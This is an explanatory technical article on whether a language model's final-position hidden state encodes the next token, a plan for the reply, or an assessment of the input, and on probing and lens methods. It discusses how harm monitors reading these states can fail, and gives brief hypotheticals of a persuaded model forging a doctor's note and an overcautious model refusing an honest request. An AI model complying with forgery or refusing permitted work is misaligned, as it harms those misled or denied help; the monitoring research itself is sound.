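# What the Final-Position Hidden State of a Language Model Represents: An Assessment of the Input or the Next Prediction

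## The final position and three accounts of what it holds

A causal language model is a neural network that predicts each token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each token, the model computes a series of vectors (long lists of numbers) called hidden states. It predicts the next token from the hidden state at the final position, which is the position of the last token in the text so far.

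Because the final position comes after all the others, people who study or monitor language models often treat its hidden state as the model's overall judgment of the input, such as that a statement is false, a request is harmful, or a reply is deceptive. But the model also needs this vector to select the next token, and the vector may hold little more than that token or a rough plan for the reply. The difference matters for safety because a monitor that detects only what the model is about to do will miss a harmful request that the model is about to carry out.

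### From tokens to a grid of hidden states

Almost all large language models are transformers. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe a transformer as a row of columns, one per token. A lookup table at the bottom of each column turns the token into a vector. The vector passes up through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more, and each layer revises it. A text of 20 tokens in a model with 30 layers therefore produces a grid of 600 hidden states, all vectors of the same length.

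A layer revises the vector in two steps. The first, attention, brings in information from other positions. The layer computes a query from the state at the current position, and a key and a value from the state at each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position's value gets, and the layer adds the weighted sum of the values to the current state. The second step is a small feedforward network (MLP) that works on one position at a time. In notation adapted from *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), with xᵢ for the state at position i as it enters a layer:

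> x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)
>
> xᵢ entering the next layer = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Both steps add to what is already there, and the running sum at one position also goes by the name of residual stream.

"Causal" means that the list x₁, …, xᵢ stops at the current position. Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". At "it", the model can draw on "chicken" and "road", but not on the later words that settle which of them "it" refers to. Processing those words doesn't change the states at "it", because information in the grid moves only up and to the right.

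The final position is the only one that can draw on the whole text, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, gives this as the reason its vector can score candidate next tokens using the entire input. This access probably also explains much of the appeal of the "overall judgment" reading, but a vector that can draw on the whole text may still retain very little of it.

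At the top of the column, the model multiplies the last layer's state by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model then draws a token, which starts a new column on the right.

In these equations, attention in each layer works on the states that enter that layer. The last layer's output enters no further layer, so only the unembedding uses it. Every later position can use the states lower in the same column through attention. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) describes the hidden states of a standard transformer as having two roles: they help predict the next token, and they supply keys and values for all later positions. The last layer's output has only the first role.

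Some evidence suggests that trained models use this. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, trained a small 12-layer transformer and tested how well a simple classifier could recover the *preceding* token from the state at each layer. The classifier's error rose from 2.16 nats at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, so information that was easy to recover at layer 10 was largely gone from the state that reached the unembedding. The result covers only one kind of information in one small model, but it shows that a claim about "the hidden state at the final position" is incomplete unless it names a layer.

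### Three tokens that can all be "the last"

It is also incomplete until we specify a token. Suppose a user types "Write a sick note signed by my doctor." Software wraps this message in a chat template before passing it to the model. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows a typical template, which is for a different family of language models but wraps messages the same way. The template has a header identifying the user, the user's message, a marker that ends the turn, and a second header identifying the assistant. The model writes its reply after the second header. Suppose it replies, "I can't write a note in your doctor's name."

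| Position | Token in the example | What the model has read | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last instruction token | the full stop after "doctor" | the whole request | a fixed end-of-turn marker |
| Last template token | the marker that closes the assistant's header | the request and the template | "I", the first word of the reply |
| Last generated token | the full stop after "name" | the request and the whole reply | an end-of-turn marker |

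The template tokens are the same for every request, so if the states at the last template token differ between two requests, the difference comes through attention, either from the request itself or from something the model had already computed about it. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) note in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* that no position before the last instruction token can represent the whole request. They compare the last instruction token with the last template token across 15 models.

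Other studies use "last token" to mean something else. *TokDrift* (2025), a study of how code models react when the same program splits into different tokens, uses the last token of each altered sequence, preferably at the middle layers, and states that this token "summarizes the information of the entire sequence". For Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, the last token is normally the 128th token of the model's own continuation, at the final layer. They found that an average over all the generated tokens captured the meaning of the input better than any single one did, but averaging over the prompt's tokens brought no such gain. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer have more candidate positions. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reads states just before the reasoning starts, at several points during it and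 at its end, to predict whether the model will call an external tool.

### What each account predicts

The **next-token account** holds that the final-position state contains mainly what the model needs to choose the next token. The model computes the probabilities for the first reply token from the last layer's state at the last template token, so that state must contain the information that determines them. The dispute is over how much else it contains. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) gives a reason to expect little more. In training, the model predicts one token at a time with the entire input available, and it normally needs only a few of the earlier tokens to do so. Many different inputs also lead to the same next token. Training on this task therefore doesn't guarantee that a state will store the rest of the input.

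In the example, the refusal opens with "I", but so would a reply that began "I'd be glad to help" and went on to forge the note. Suppose two chats lead to these two different replies, but the model assigns the same probabilities to the first word in both. On a strict next-token account, their last-layer vectors at the last template token should be nearly the same, or differ only in ways that have no effect.

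On the **plan account**, those two vectors differ because the state also holds features of the reply beyond its first word, such as whether it will be a refusal or whether it will be short. A plan in this sense can be a tendency, since the model samples its tokens at random after the state is complete, and the same state can lead to a refusal on one occasion and a forged note on the next. Mishra and colleagues therefore define the plan as the model's propensity to refuse.

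On the **assessment account**, the state holds a judgment of the whole input that is separate from the model's reply. The vector would mark the request as a forgery whether or not the model complies. If a more persuasive wording gets the model to write the note, the vector should be close to those of other requests the model is willing to fulfil on the plan account, but close to those of other forgeries on the assessment account. If an overcautious model refuses an honest request ("Write a note to tell the school my daughter is ill"), the vector should be close to those of other refused requests on the plan account, but close to those of other honest requests on the assessment account. A safety monitor depends on the assessment account being at least partly true, because it is meant to catch cases where the model's behavior has already failed.

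The accounts' predictions depend on which position is read. At the last instruction token, the next token is a template marker whatever the request was, so the next-token account gives no reason to expect a representation of forgery in the last layer there. If one appears in an earlier layer at that position, it could be a judgment, an early plan, or information that later positions will use for either. At the last generated token, there is no reply left to plan, and an end-of-turn marker follows almost any finished answer. A monitor that reads this position is meant to detect an assessment of the whole exchange, including the model's own reply.

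These accounts differ mainly in emphasis, and the architecture allows all of them to be true at once. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a hidden state has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Different layers can write to different subspaces (separate sets of directions in the vector) without disturbing one another, and what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. They also found that the unembedding interacts mostly with a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. A vector could therefore carry the word "I" in one subspace, a leaning towards refusal in another and a mark for forgery in a third, in proportions that change from layer to layer.

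This makes life difficult for anyone who wants to interpret a single reading. Mishra and colleagues write the score of a harm monitor as a mixture:

> score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise

The judgment combines features of the request that bear on harm, such as its topic and the act it asks for. The model forms its plan from much the same features, so the score alone is not enough to determine a and b. On ordinary requests, well-trained models refuse most of what is harmful and little else, so a monitor that reads only the plan will still look accurate.

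### Decoding a property and showing that the model uses it

Researchers usually look for a property in a hidden state by training a probe. They collect a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, label each one (forgery or no forgery), record the hidden state at a chosen position and layer, and fit a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the vector by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. If the probe does well on inputs it was not trained on, the property is decodable.

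A probe can decode a property from a hidden state even if the model has not computed that property. A probe for forgery may have learned that forgery requests tend to contain the words "signed by", which a classifier with no access to the model could learn just as well. A powerful probe may also compute the property itself from simpler information in the vector. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, caution that probing tends to overestimate what a state contains for this reason, and that its results may mean little without a sensible baseline.

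Even a sound probe can't show whether the model uses the information it finds, as an experiment by Wu and colleagues with tiny two-layer transformers illustrates. The input was a sequence of random numbers. At each position the correct output was sometimes the current number, and sometimes a sum of sines computed from the previous ten. The sine of the current number never helped predict the current output, but it was useful at later positions, and the models learned to compute it in advance. Linear probes could still find that sine in the final hidden state, just below the unembedding, where no other position could read it and the unembedding discarded it. Because layers add to the residual stream and seldom clear it, larger models should also have leftover information like this.

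A more demanding test is to decode information that the model's output does not reveal. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures of simple objects to three models that accept images and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. They probed the states that produce the first reply token. At the best layer, the probes recovered the colors and the number of the *other* objects almost perfectly, though the question had not mentioned them. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mainly contained information relevant to the answer. These results count against a strict next-token account, at least below the last layer. They give weaker support to the assessment account, since the color of a cube in the background is part of the input rather than a judgment about it.

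To find out whether the model uses a property, researchers have to change the hidden state and see how the output changes. In steering, they add a direction to the state. If v is the direction that separates forgeries from honest requests, they replace the state h with h + αv for some strength α and check whether the model starts to refuse honest requests. In patching, they copy the state from one run into another. For example, they might copy a single vector from "Write a thank-you note to my doctor" into the run on the sick note and check whether the model still refuses.

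Kim patched the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, in modified transformers that keep memory and prediction separate. Kim corrupted an earlier passage the model needed to copy from, then restored the clean output of one head. In six of eight trained models, this recovered between 23% and 50% of the lost preference for the right token. In the other two, it recovered about 10%, roughly what a random replacement could achieve.

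Interventions can also be ambiguous. If steering towards "forgery" makes the model refuse, the added direction may have changed the model's judgment of the request, or it may have directly made the words "I can't" more likely. To separate these explanations, an experiment needs a case in which the changed judgment and the push towards refusal would lead to different words. The effect also depends on the layer. A change to the last layer's state can affect only the next token, while a change at an earlier layer may leave that token the same and alter the reply twenty words later. An experimenter who checks only the next token would then wrongly conclude that the model does not use the property.

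The assessment account also predicts that the model can use its judgment of the input to answer questions that come later. After the request for a sick note, for example, the user might ask, "Would this note deceive anyone?" A correct answer would not by itself show that the judgment was already present at the end of the request, because the model can still attend to the words of the request and form the judgment after the question is asked. To show that it was already present, researchers would have to change the hidden state at the end of the request, leave the words as they are, and find that the later answer changes as well.

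## What next-token training requires a hidden state to contain

In a toy language with only two texts, "a c d a" and "b c d b", which occur equally often, the token after c is always d. The state at c can therefore be identical for the two texts without making the prediction of d any worse. Predicting the token after d does require the first letter, but a transformer's attention at d can read it from the first position, where the lower layers still hold it, so the state at c doesn't have to contain it.

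A recurrent network, the usual design for language models before the transformer, can't do this. It keeps a single vector, updated with each token, so at d it has only the token d and the vector left over from c. If that vector has lost the letter, the network can only guess how the text ends. Training therefore pushes a recurrent network to carry the letter through a position where the letter is useless. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) starts from this contrast: because a transformer can look up past tokens whenever it needs them, nothing in its design pushes it to compress the past into each state.

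*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar example into a proof. The texts are ACA and BCB. The paper constructs by hand a next-token predictor with the lowest possible loss. It loses one bit on the first letter, which is a coin flip, and nothing after that. Since C follows both A and B, the vector it predicts from is (−1, 1) after either letter, so no function of that vector can recover which text has begun.

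Predicting several tokens at once doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, the texts are DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, so D is followed by two equal letters and S by two different ones. After either opening, each of the next two tokens is equally likely to be A or B. A model that predicts each of these tokens separately can therefore use the same vector after D and after S and still do as well as possible, although the two openings lead to different texts.

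Training can fail to produce a plan even when good prediction requires one. Hu and colleagues study a puzzle in which several paths lead away from a start node. The model is given a list of the links, the start and a goal, and must write out the path from start to goal. Only the first step is hard, because it depends on which path ends at the goal. Each later step follows the only link onward. Ordinary transformers soon learned the easy steps but chose the first one at random, so with five paths they were right at most one time in five. Hu and colleagues prove that once a model has mastered the easy steps, learning the first is at least as hard as learning to tell whether a string of bits has an odd or even sum, which gradient training is known to do poorly.

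### Beliefs about the source of a text

In ordinary text, much of what comes next depends on causes that the text reveals only bit by bit, such as who is writing and why. A good predictor should keep track of them in some form. Statisticians call a summary of data sufficient if it is as useful as the data themselves for a given purpose, and Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, apply this idea to prediction. A summary s of the tokens so far is predictively sufficient if

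> p(next token | all tokens so far) = p(next token | s)

A model computes its prediction from a single state, so if the prediction is perfect, that state must summarize everything in the input that is relevant to it. Zhang and colleagues work out what this summary can be for three kinds of data. For numbers drawn independently from one distribution with unknown parameters, it is the classical sufficient statistic, such as the mean and variance of the numbers so far. For a hidden Markov model, a source that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each, it is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If the source is one of a fixed list of candidates, the probability of each candidate given the tokens so far is enough.

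They then trained three-layer transformers on synthetic data of each kind and fitted probes, most of them linear, to the state at the last token. When the data were points from one of 784 possible rectangles, a probe identified the rectangle 87.3% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% after 50. For numbers drawn from a bell curve, the probes recovered both the mean and the spread. From the state after the tenth number, they recovered that number perfectly but not the other nine, so the state was closer to a summary of the numbers than a copy of them.

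For a hidden Markov model with four hidden states, a probe recovered the probabilities of the next hidden state with 90.8% accuracy. Accuracy was only 59.8% for the next hidden state on the single most likely path through the sequence, which the theory doesn't require the language model to represent. The comparison is slightly unfair because the most likely path also depends on tokens the language model had not yet read. A probe of the language model's state one token later reached 80.8% on that path.

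The hidden Markov result is weaker evidence against the next-token account than it looks. With four hidden states and a vocabulary of 64 tokens, different beliefs about the hidden state almost always lead to different next-token probabilities, so a vector that held only those probabilities would also reveal the belief. The bell-curve result is stronger evidence, because the best prediction there was the mean so far, and the probes also recovered the spread, which the model did not need for that prediction.

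A cleaner test needs different beliefs that lead to the same next-token probabilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, built one. For them, a belief state is the probability distribution over the source's hidden states that an ideal observer would hold after reading the text so far. Suppose η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T(x) is the matrix that gives the chance of emitting token x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. After token x, the observer's belief becomes

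> η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

One of their sources endlessly repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who joins in the middle and reads "01" knows that a random bit comes next. An observer who reads "10" can't tell which of the two was the random bit, so the next token is either a fixed 0 or a fixed 1. Both observers give 0 and 1 equal probability, but for different reasons. If a 0 now appears, the first observer will be certain that another 0 follows, and the second will be certain that a 1 does.

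Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two other sources and used linear regression to look for the beliefs. In the first, called Mess3, the next-token probabilities largely preserve the differences between beliefs. The possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the regression recovered the same fractal from the last layer's states. The second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which share their next-token probabilities. The regression failed on every individual layer, including the last, and succeeded only when the researchers joined the states from all layers at one position into one vector. The distances between the resulting points closely matched the distances between true beliefs (R² of 0.95) but not those between next-token probabilities (R² of 0.31).

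So the transformer did keep distinctions that it didn't need for its next prediction, but they could not be read linearly from the vector that reached the unembedding. Shai and colleagues suggest that an optimal transformer may have to hold the complete belief state somewhere in its layers at every position. This can't be a strict requirement, because in the toy language no layer at c has to hold the first letter, but it may still describe what training usually produces. Shai and colleagues studied sources with at most five hidden states and three tokens, and they point out that for natural language the full set of beliefs would not fit into the residual stream without compression.

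A belief about the source of a text comes close to an assessment. If some requests for a sick note come from forgers and others from worried parents, and the two groups write different things next, a predictor does better by tracking which group wrote the request. But the theory gives no reason to expect a judgment that would not affect any likely continuation.

### Why two prompts almost never share a state

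The state at c can be the same for both texts in the toy language, but in a trained transformer it almost certainly differs. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that different prompts lead to different last-layer states at their last tokens with probability one.

The proof assumes that the vocabulary and context length are finite and that every component of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. It also assumes that the initial weights are drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and that training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the squared distance between the final states of two prompts is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that the initial weights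 have probability zero of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. They then show that gradient descent can't concentrate the distribution of weights on that set, so the probability remains zero after training.

A person can still build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. But when the researchers compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models, they found no two that were the same. They counted two states as the same if the distance between them was below 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last.

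Hu and colleagues' hand-built predictor, which has identical vectors after A and B, is one of the exceptions. Training won't produce exactly this predictor, but it may come close, and the theorem sets no minimum distance between states.

The theorem also makes "contains" a very weak word. Hu and colleagues count a vector as a belief state if some function could generate the rest of the text from it with the right probabilities. When every prompt has its own vector, such a function always exists, because it can look up the prompt that produced the vector and continue from there. By this standard, nearly every transformer has belief states at its last layer, even an untrained one with random weights. The same applies to judgments. Someone with unlimited skill could recover the sick-note request from the vector and decide whether it involves forgery, but they could do the same from the original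 text, so this doesn't show that the vector represents the judgment.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the cause when a probe fails. That is true in their sense of information, but it doesn't help decide between the three accounts, which differ on what the model has computed and put in usable form. Even recovering the words is hard. Their algorithm reconstructs prompts exactly, but it works token by token and needs the hidden state at every position. They leave efficient recovery from the final state alone to future work.

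*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* applies a stricter test. It accepts that practically every model gives each text in a finite set its own state, so it counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse within a fixed computing budget, about 96 hours on a V100, an older AI chip. Next-token training doesn't guarantee that a model will pass this test, and trained decoders recovered little of long inputs from the final states of causal models. This result is consistent with the theorem, which requires two states to differ but doesn't require that anyone can decode the difference.

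### Blocking the training signal between positions

A transformer doesn't need to store the letter at c, but training might lead it to do so. During training, the error at each position produces a gradient, which indicates how to change every weight to reduce that error. The gradient from the error after d flows back through attention into the computations at earlier positions, including c. If storing the letter at c helps the prediction after d, training can adjust the weights so that the model stores it there.

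Wu and colleagues (2024) call this pre-caching, meaning that the model computes something at one position only because it is useful at later positions. Their alternative explanation, breadcrumbs, is that the features that help at the current position are the same ones that help at later positions, so the model doesn't have to prepare for them. For instance, when a model reads "doctor", a feature for medical topics helps predict both the next word and words in the following sentence.

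To measure how much pre-caching matters, they trained models "myopically". In myopic training, the model can still attend to earlier positions, but the error at one position can't change how the model computes the states at earlier ones. Each state is therefore trained only to predict its own next token, even though later positions also use it. The myopia gap is the difference in loss (average prediction error, lower is better) between a myopic model and an ordinary one.

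Ordinary training can produce preparation for later tokens when a task requires it. On the synthetic task with sums of sines, ordinary models had a normalized error between 0.003 and 0.096, while myopic models had an error between 0.97 and 1.26. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

The result was different for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a model that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the ordinary model's benefit from context without preparing for later tokens. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where it could devote all its capacity to the next token, but fell behind as the text grew longer.

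They also froze the ordinary model and trained a second one to predict from the first one's stored states. The second model did not have to prepare anything for later positions, and its loss was 3.26. Preparing for future predictions therefore raised the ordinary model's loss on present ones by only about 0.02.

Among Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew steadily from the 70-million-parameter model upward, and Wu and colleagues concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the larger ones. This part of the evidence is weaker. Their 10 million short passages were too few to train the larger models from scratch, so they continued training existing models instead. A model that had already learned to pre-cache would have to unlearn it, so some of the gap may reflect performance lost in that change. Passages of 64 tokens also limit long-range preparation,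 and even the largest of these models is far smaller than those companies now deploy.

### Three sources of the training signal

Myopic training removes pre-caching as a source of seemingly useless features, but a hidden state can still contain them because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at some positions, the model may compute it at others too. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) separate this effect from pre-caching in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*.

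They pick one hidden state, at a given position and layer, and divide the training gradient into three parts:

- The *direct* part comes from the error on the very next token and passes through the chosen state.
- The *pre-cached* part comes from errors on later tokens and passes through the chosen state by way of attention.
- The *shared* part doesn't pass through the chosen state at all. It can still change that state, because it changes weights that the model uses everywhere.

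To measure the direct, pre-cached and shared parts of the gradient, the researchers compute the gradient once as usual and once with its flow blocked at the chosen hidden state. The shared part is the gradient that remains when the flow is blocked. The rest is direct if it came from the error on the next token and pre-cached if it came from the error on a later token. The three parts add up exactly to the full gradient.

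To trace individual features, they next train a model, find a feature's direction with a linear probe, and repeat the training run from the same starting weights with the data in the same order. At each step they record how far each part of the gradient moves the state towards its final value along that direction.

The first test of the idea was a small puzzle. A model reads ten random tokens, then has to predict the tokens that most often followed an A among them. Marking each token that follows an A helps with this later prediction, but it doesn't help the model predict the next token while it reads the first ten, since they are random. Two-layer models trained with neither pre-caching nor shared weights represented the mark worst. None of the myopic models learned the puzzle.

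Rofin and colleagues ran a richer test with Othello, training a six-layer transformer on lists of moves from random games. The model never saw the board, but probes could recover which player held each square. At any point in a game, only some squares affect which moves are legal next. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each part of the gradient influenced the representation of these squares and of the others. A positive value means that part of the gradient pushed the model towards representing that kind of square.

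| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct part is indistinguishable from zero. The model still represents these squares, though less well, largely because it needs the same features at other points in the game. Pre-caching contributes a little, and shared circuits probably contribute more. Finding a feature that the next token doesn't need therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is planning ahead. The figures come from a single trained model and the 16 central squares.

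Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Ordinary models reached a loss of 2.53 and myopic ones 3.29. Parts of speech and grammatical roles were about equally easy to decode from both, so the models could learn simple syntax without pre-caching. Pre-caching did influence one feature, a token's position in the story.

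The gap of 0.76, measured in a much smaller model, is about six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2. Different methods probably explain part of this. Wu and colleagues let later errors adjust the weights that turn an earlier state into keys and values, while Rofin and colleagues block those adjustments too, which makes it harder for a myopic model to learn to use earlier tokens. Rofin and colleagues also trained for only 1,000 steps, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

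For a larger model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, repeating the training run would have cost too much. Rofin and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into thousands of separate features, on the states at layer 15. They removed one feature at a time at a single token and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

> Q = total change in the later predictions / change in the next prediction

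A high Q suggests that a feature is pre-cached, and a low Q suggests that it is direct. Features with very high or very low Q were related to code or formal structure more often than other features.

Researchers can often decode words several tokens ahead from a single hidden state. Rofin and colleagues tested whether pre-caching explains this. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further on and checked which features the maps relied on. If pre-caching were the explanation, the features that best predict later words should have a high Q. The correlation with Q was negative at every distance, so the maps relied more on direct features. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

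The finding removes some support for the plan account but does not refute it. A state that predicts the word after next may contain features useful for both words. But Q counts effects over only about ten tokens, and the maps test for particular nearby words. A decision to refuse might affect a whole reply without making any of those words easier to predict.

### Deep and shallow layers

The last layer's output goes only to the unembedding, and no later position attends to it, so the pre-cached part of the gradient is zero at that layer. The direct part fits the state to the next token. Any other information in the state comes from shared weights or is carried up from earlier layers. In the Othello model, probes always did worse on the squares that don't affect the next move than on those that do, and the gap grew with depth.

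All three parts of the gradient act on the lowest layers, but the model has had little chance to combine information by that point. Even finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it takes two layers of attention, and a judgment about a whole request presumably takes more. Next-token training therefore gives more reason to look for plans and assessments in the middle layers than in the lowest or highest ones.

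Adding a training objective can change what the last-layer state must contain. Teoh and colleagues add a second objective, in which a small network has to predict the model's next last-layer state from the current one and the next token. They prove that a model that satisfies both objectives perfectly has a belief state at its last layer. The small network can then generate the rest of the sequence from that state by repeatedly predicting a token and updating the state.

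They tested this on taxi routes through Manhattan, where the model reads the turns so far. On familiar kinds of route, the ordinary and modified models both chose a legal turn every time. But the ordinary model's last-layer states had about 160 effective dimensions, compared with about 53 for the modified model's. When the researchers replaced three quarters of the turns with random detours, the ordinary model still completed 85% of the routes and the modified one 95%. On TinyStories, the modified models' states were also the best of those tested for predicting tokens up to 20 places ahead. The ordinary model thus predicted the next token just as well, even though its states were less compact and, on the stories, less informative about distant tokens.

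The same reasoning applies to token positions in a chat, although developers also train chat models by rewarding whole replies, which none of these experiments covers. A fixed marker follows the last instruction token, so a judgment of the request at that position has to come from preparation for the reply or from circuits that are useful elsewhere. At the last generated token, pre-caching is of no use unless the conversation continues, so an assessment of the finished reply would have to come mainly from circuits that the model learned because they help in the middle of other texts.

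## Decoding hidden states into words: the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

Researchers can use a probe to look for a plan or an assessment in a model's middle layers, but only one they have thought of and labeled in advance. A lens translates a hidden state from any layer into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens without needing labels, so it can reveal things nobody was looking for. The results depend heavily on the translation method, and different lenses can produce quite different words from the same state.

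### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It treats a middle layer as though it were the last one. If h is the hidden state at some layer and position, and W is the unembedding, then

> logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before the unembedding anyway. For the sick-note request, a researcher might take the state at the last template token after layer 15 of 30, skip the other 15 layers and see which tokens score highest. If "I" comes out on top, the model already leans towards "I" at that depth.

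This works only if the middle layers represent words in the same directions as the last layer. That assumption is reasonably accurate in late layers, where few additions to the residual stream remain. In earlier layers, the lens often returns meaningless fragments of words.

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens to correct for this. Before the unembedding, it applies an affine map, which consists of a matrix A and a constant vector b. Each layer ℓ has its own pair:

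> tuned lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

Researchers run ordinary text through the model and adjust A and b, keeping the model's weights fixed, until the lens's probabilities match the model's final next-token probabilities as closely as possible.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) summarizes what researchers have learned by decoding middle layers this way. Predictions form gradually across layers. Multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before they produce a word in the target language. False worked examples in a prompt make the prediction less accurate only after a critical layer. The sequence of tuned-lens predictions across layers can help detect malicious inputs.

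Both lenses express a state as a guess at the next token, so they can miss other information in it. Suppose the state at the last template token clearly signals forgery, but the reply starts with "I" whether or not the input is forged. The signal doesn't help the tuned lens match the final probabilities, so training doesn't push A and b to preserve it. The logit lens will also miss the signal if it lies in directions that don't affect the logits. A readout that looks like a next-token guess is therefore weak evidence that the state holds nothing else.

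### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) instead asked which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and report results mainly for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose we nudge the state at layer ℓ and position t very slightly. The nudge passes up through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions, so it shifts the final-layer states at position t and at every position t′ after it. For a small enough nudge, the shift is proportional to the nudge. The matrix that relates the two is the Jacobian, written ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t. The lens uses its average:

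> J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t
>
> Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. To compute J_ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the model's pretraining data. They ran one backward pass per sequence for each dimension of the residual stream, then averaged the results over positions and then over sequences to get one matrix per layer. For Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last sometimes added noise. Lenses made from only 10 sequences still beat the logit and tuned lenses on their tests.

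Averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one prompt. In a prompt that asks for antonyms, nudging the state towards "big" might promote "small". Over many prompts such effects should largely cancel, leaving the words that a direction generally promotes. However, J_ℓ describes only the effects of tiny nudges in an average context, and because it is computed on sequences of 128 tokens, it can't include effects on a reply several hundred tokens later.

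Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model has to work out a known word that appears neither in the input nor as the next token. The Jacobian lens recovered these words best on all six sets, though it beat the logit lens only modestly on two. The tuned lens did worst, and recovered almost none of the words on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. One question required identifying Mars to reach the answer, "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens gave "red" from the first of those depths onward.

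The order reverses when the lenses are tested on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens is then best at every layer, and the Jacobian lens is worst through most of the network. The tuned lens learns what usually follows from a given state, including what later layers will compute from it. The Jacobian lens tracks which tokens a small change to the state would promote, so it is less likely to show the model's final prediction early. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's better predictions come almost entirely from b, which is the same for every input, so they reveal little about the state.

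Most of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens seems to come from counting effects on later positions. A variant that counts only the effect on the present position recovers unspoken words just slightly better than the logit lens. This makes sense if a model retrieves facts before using them. After the name "Marie Curie", the next token is probably "was" or a comma, but "radium" may well follow within a sentence or two. If the state at "Curie" already represents radium, a lens that counts later effects is more likely to detect it. Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless report that their qualitative results hold for either variant.

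*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the Jacobian lens as a way of decoding "computational dispositions". A disposition to say a word can come from a plan to say it or from a judgment that the word would express if someone asked, and the lens alone doesn't distinguish between them.

### Early, middle and final layers

When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", the model only counted to five. The Jacobian-lens readouts at the tokens of its reply included "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress although neither word appears in the prompt or the reply. "Thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness" also ranked near the top. The readout changed to the next number only in the last few layers.

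The same shift appears when the model copies a sentence containing "crookedly" while instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits. At the token "ook", the readout in intermediate layers includes "fruit" and "thinking", and "orange" ranks first across a range of them. In the final layers, the top token becomes "edly", which completes the word.
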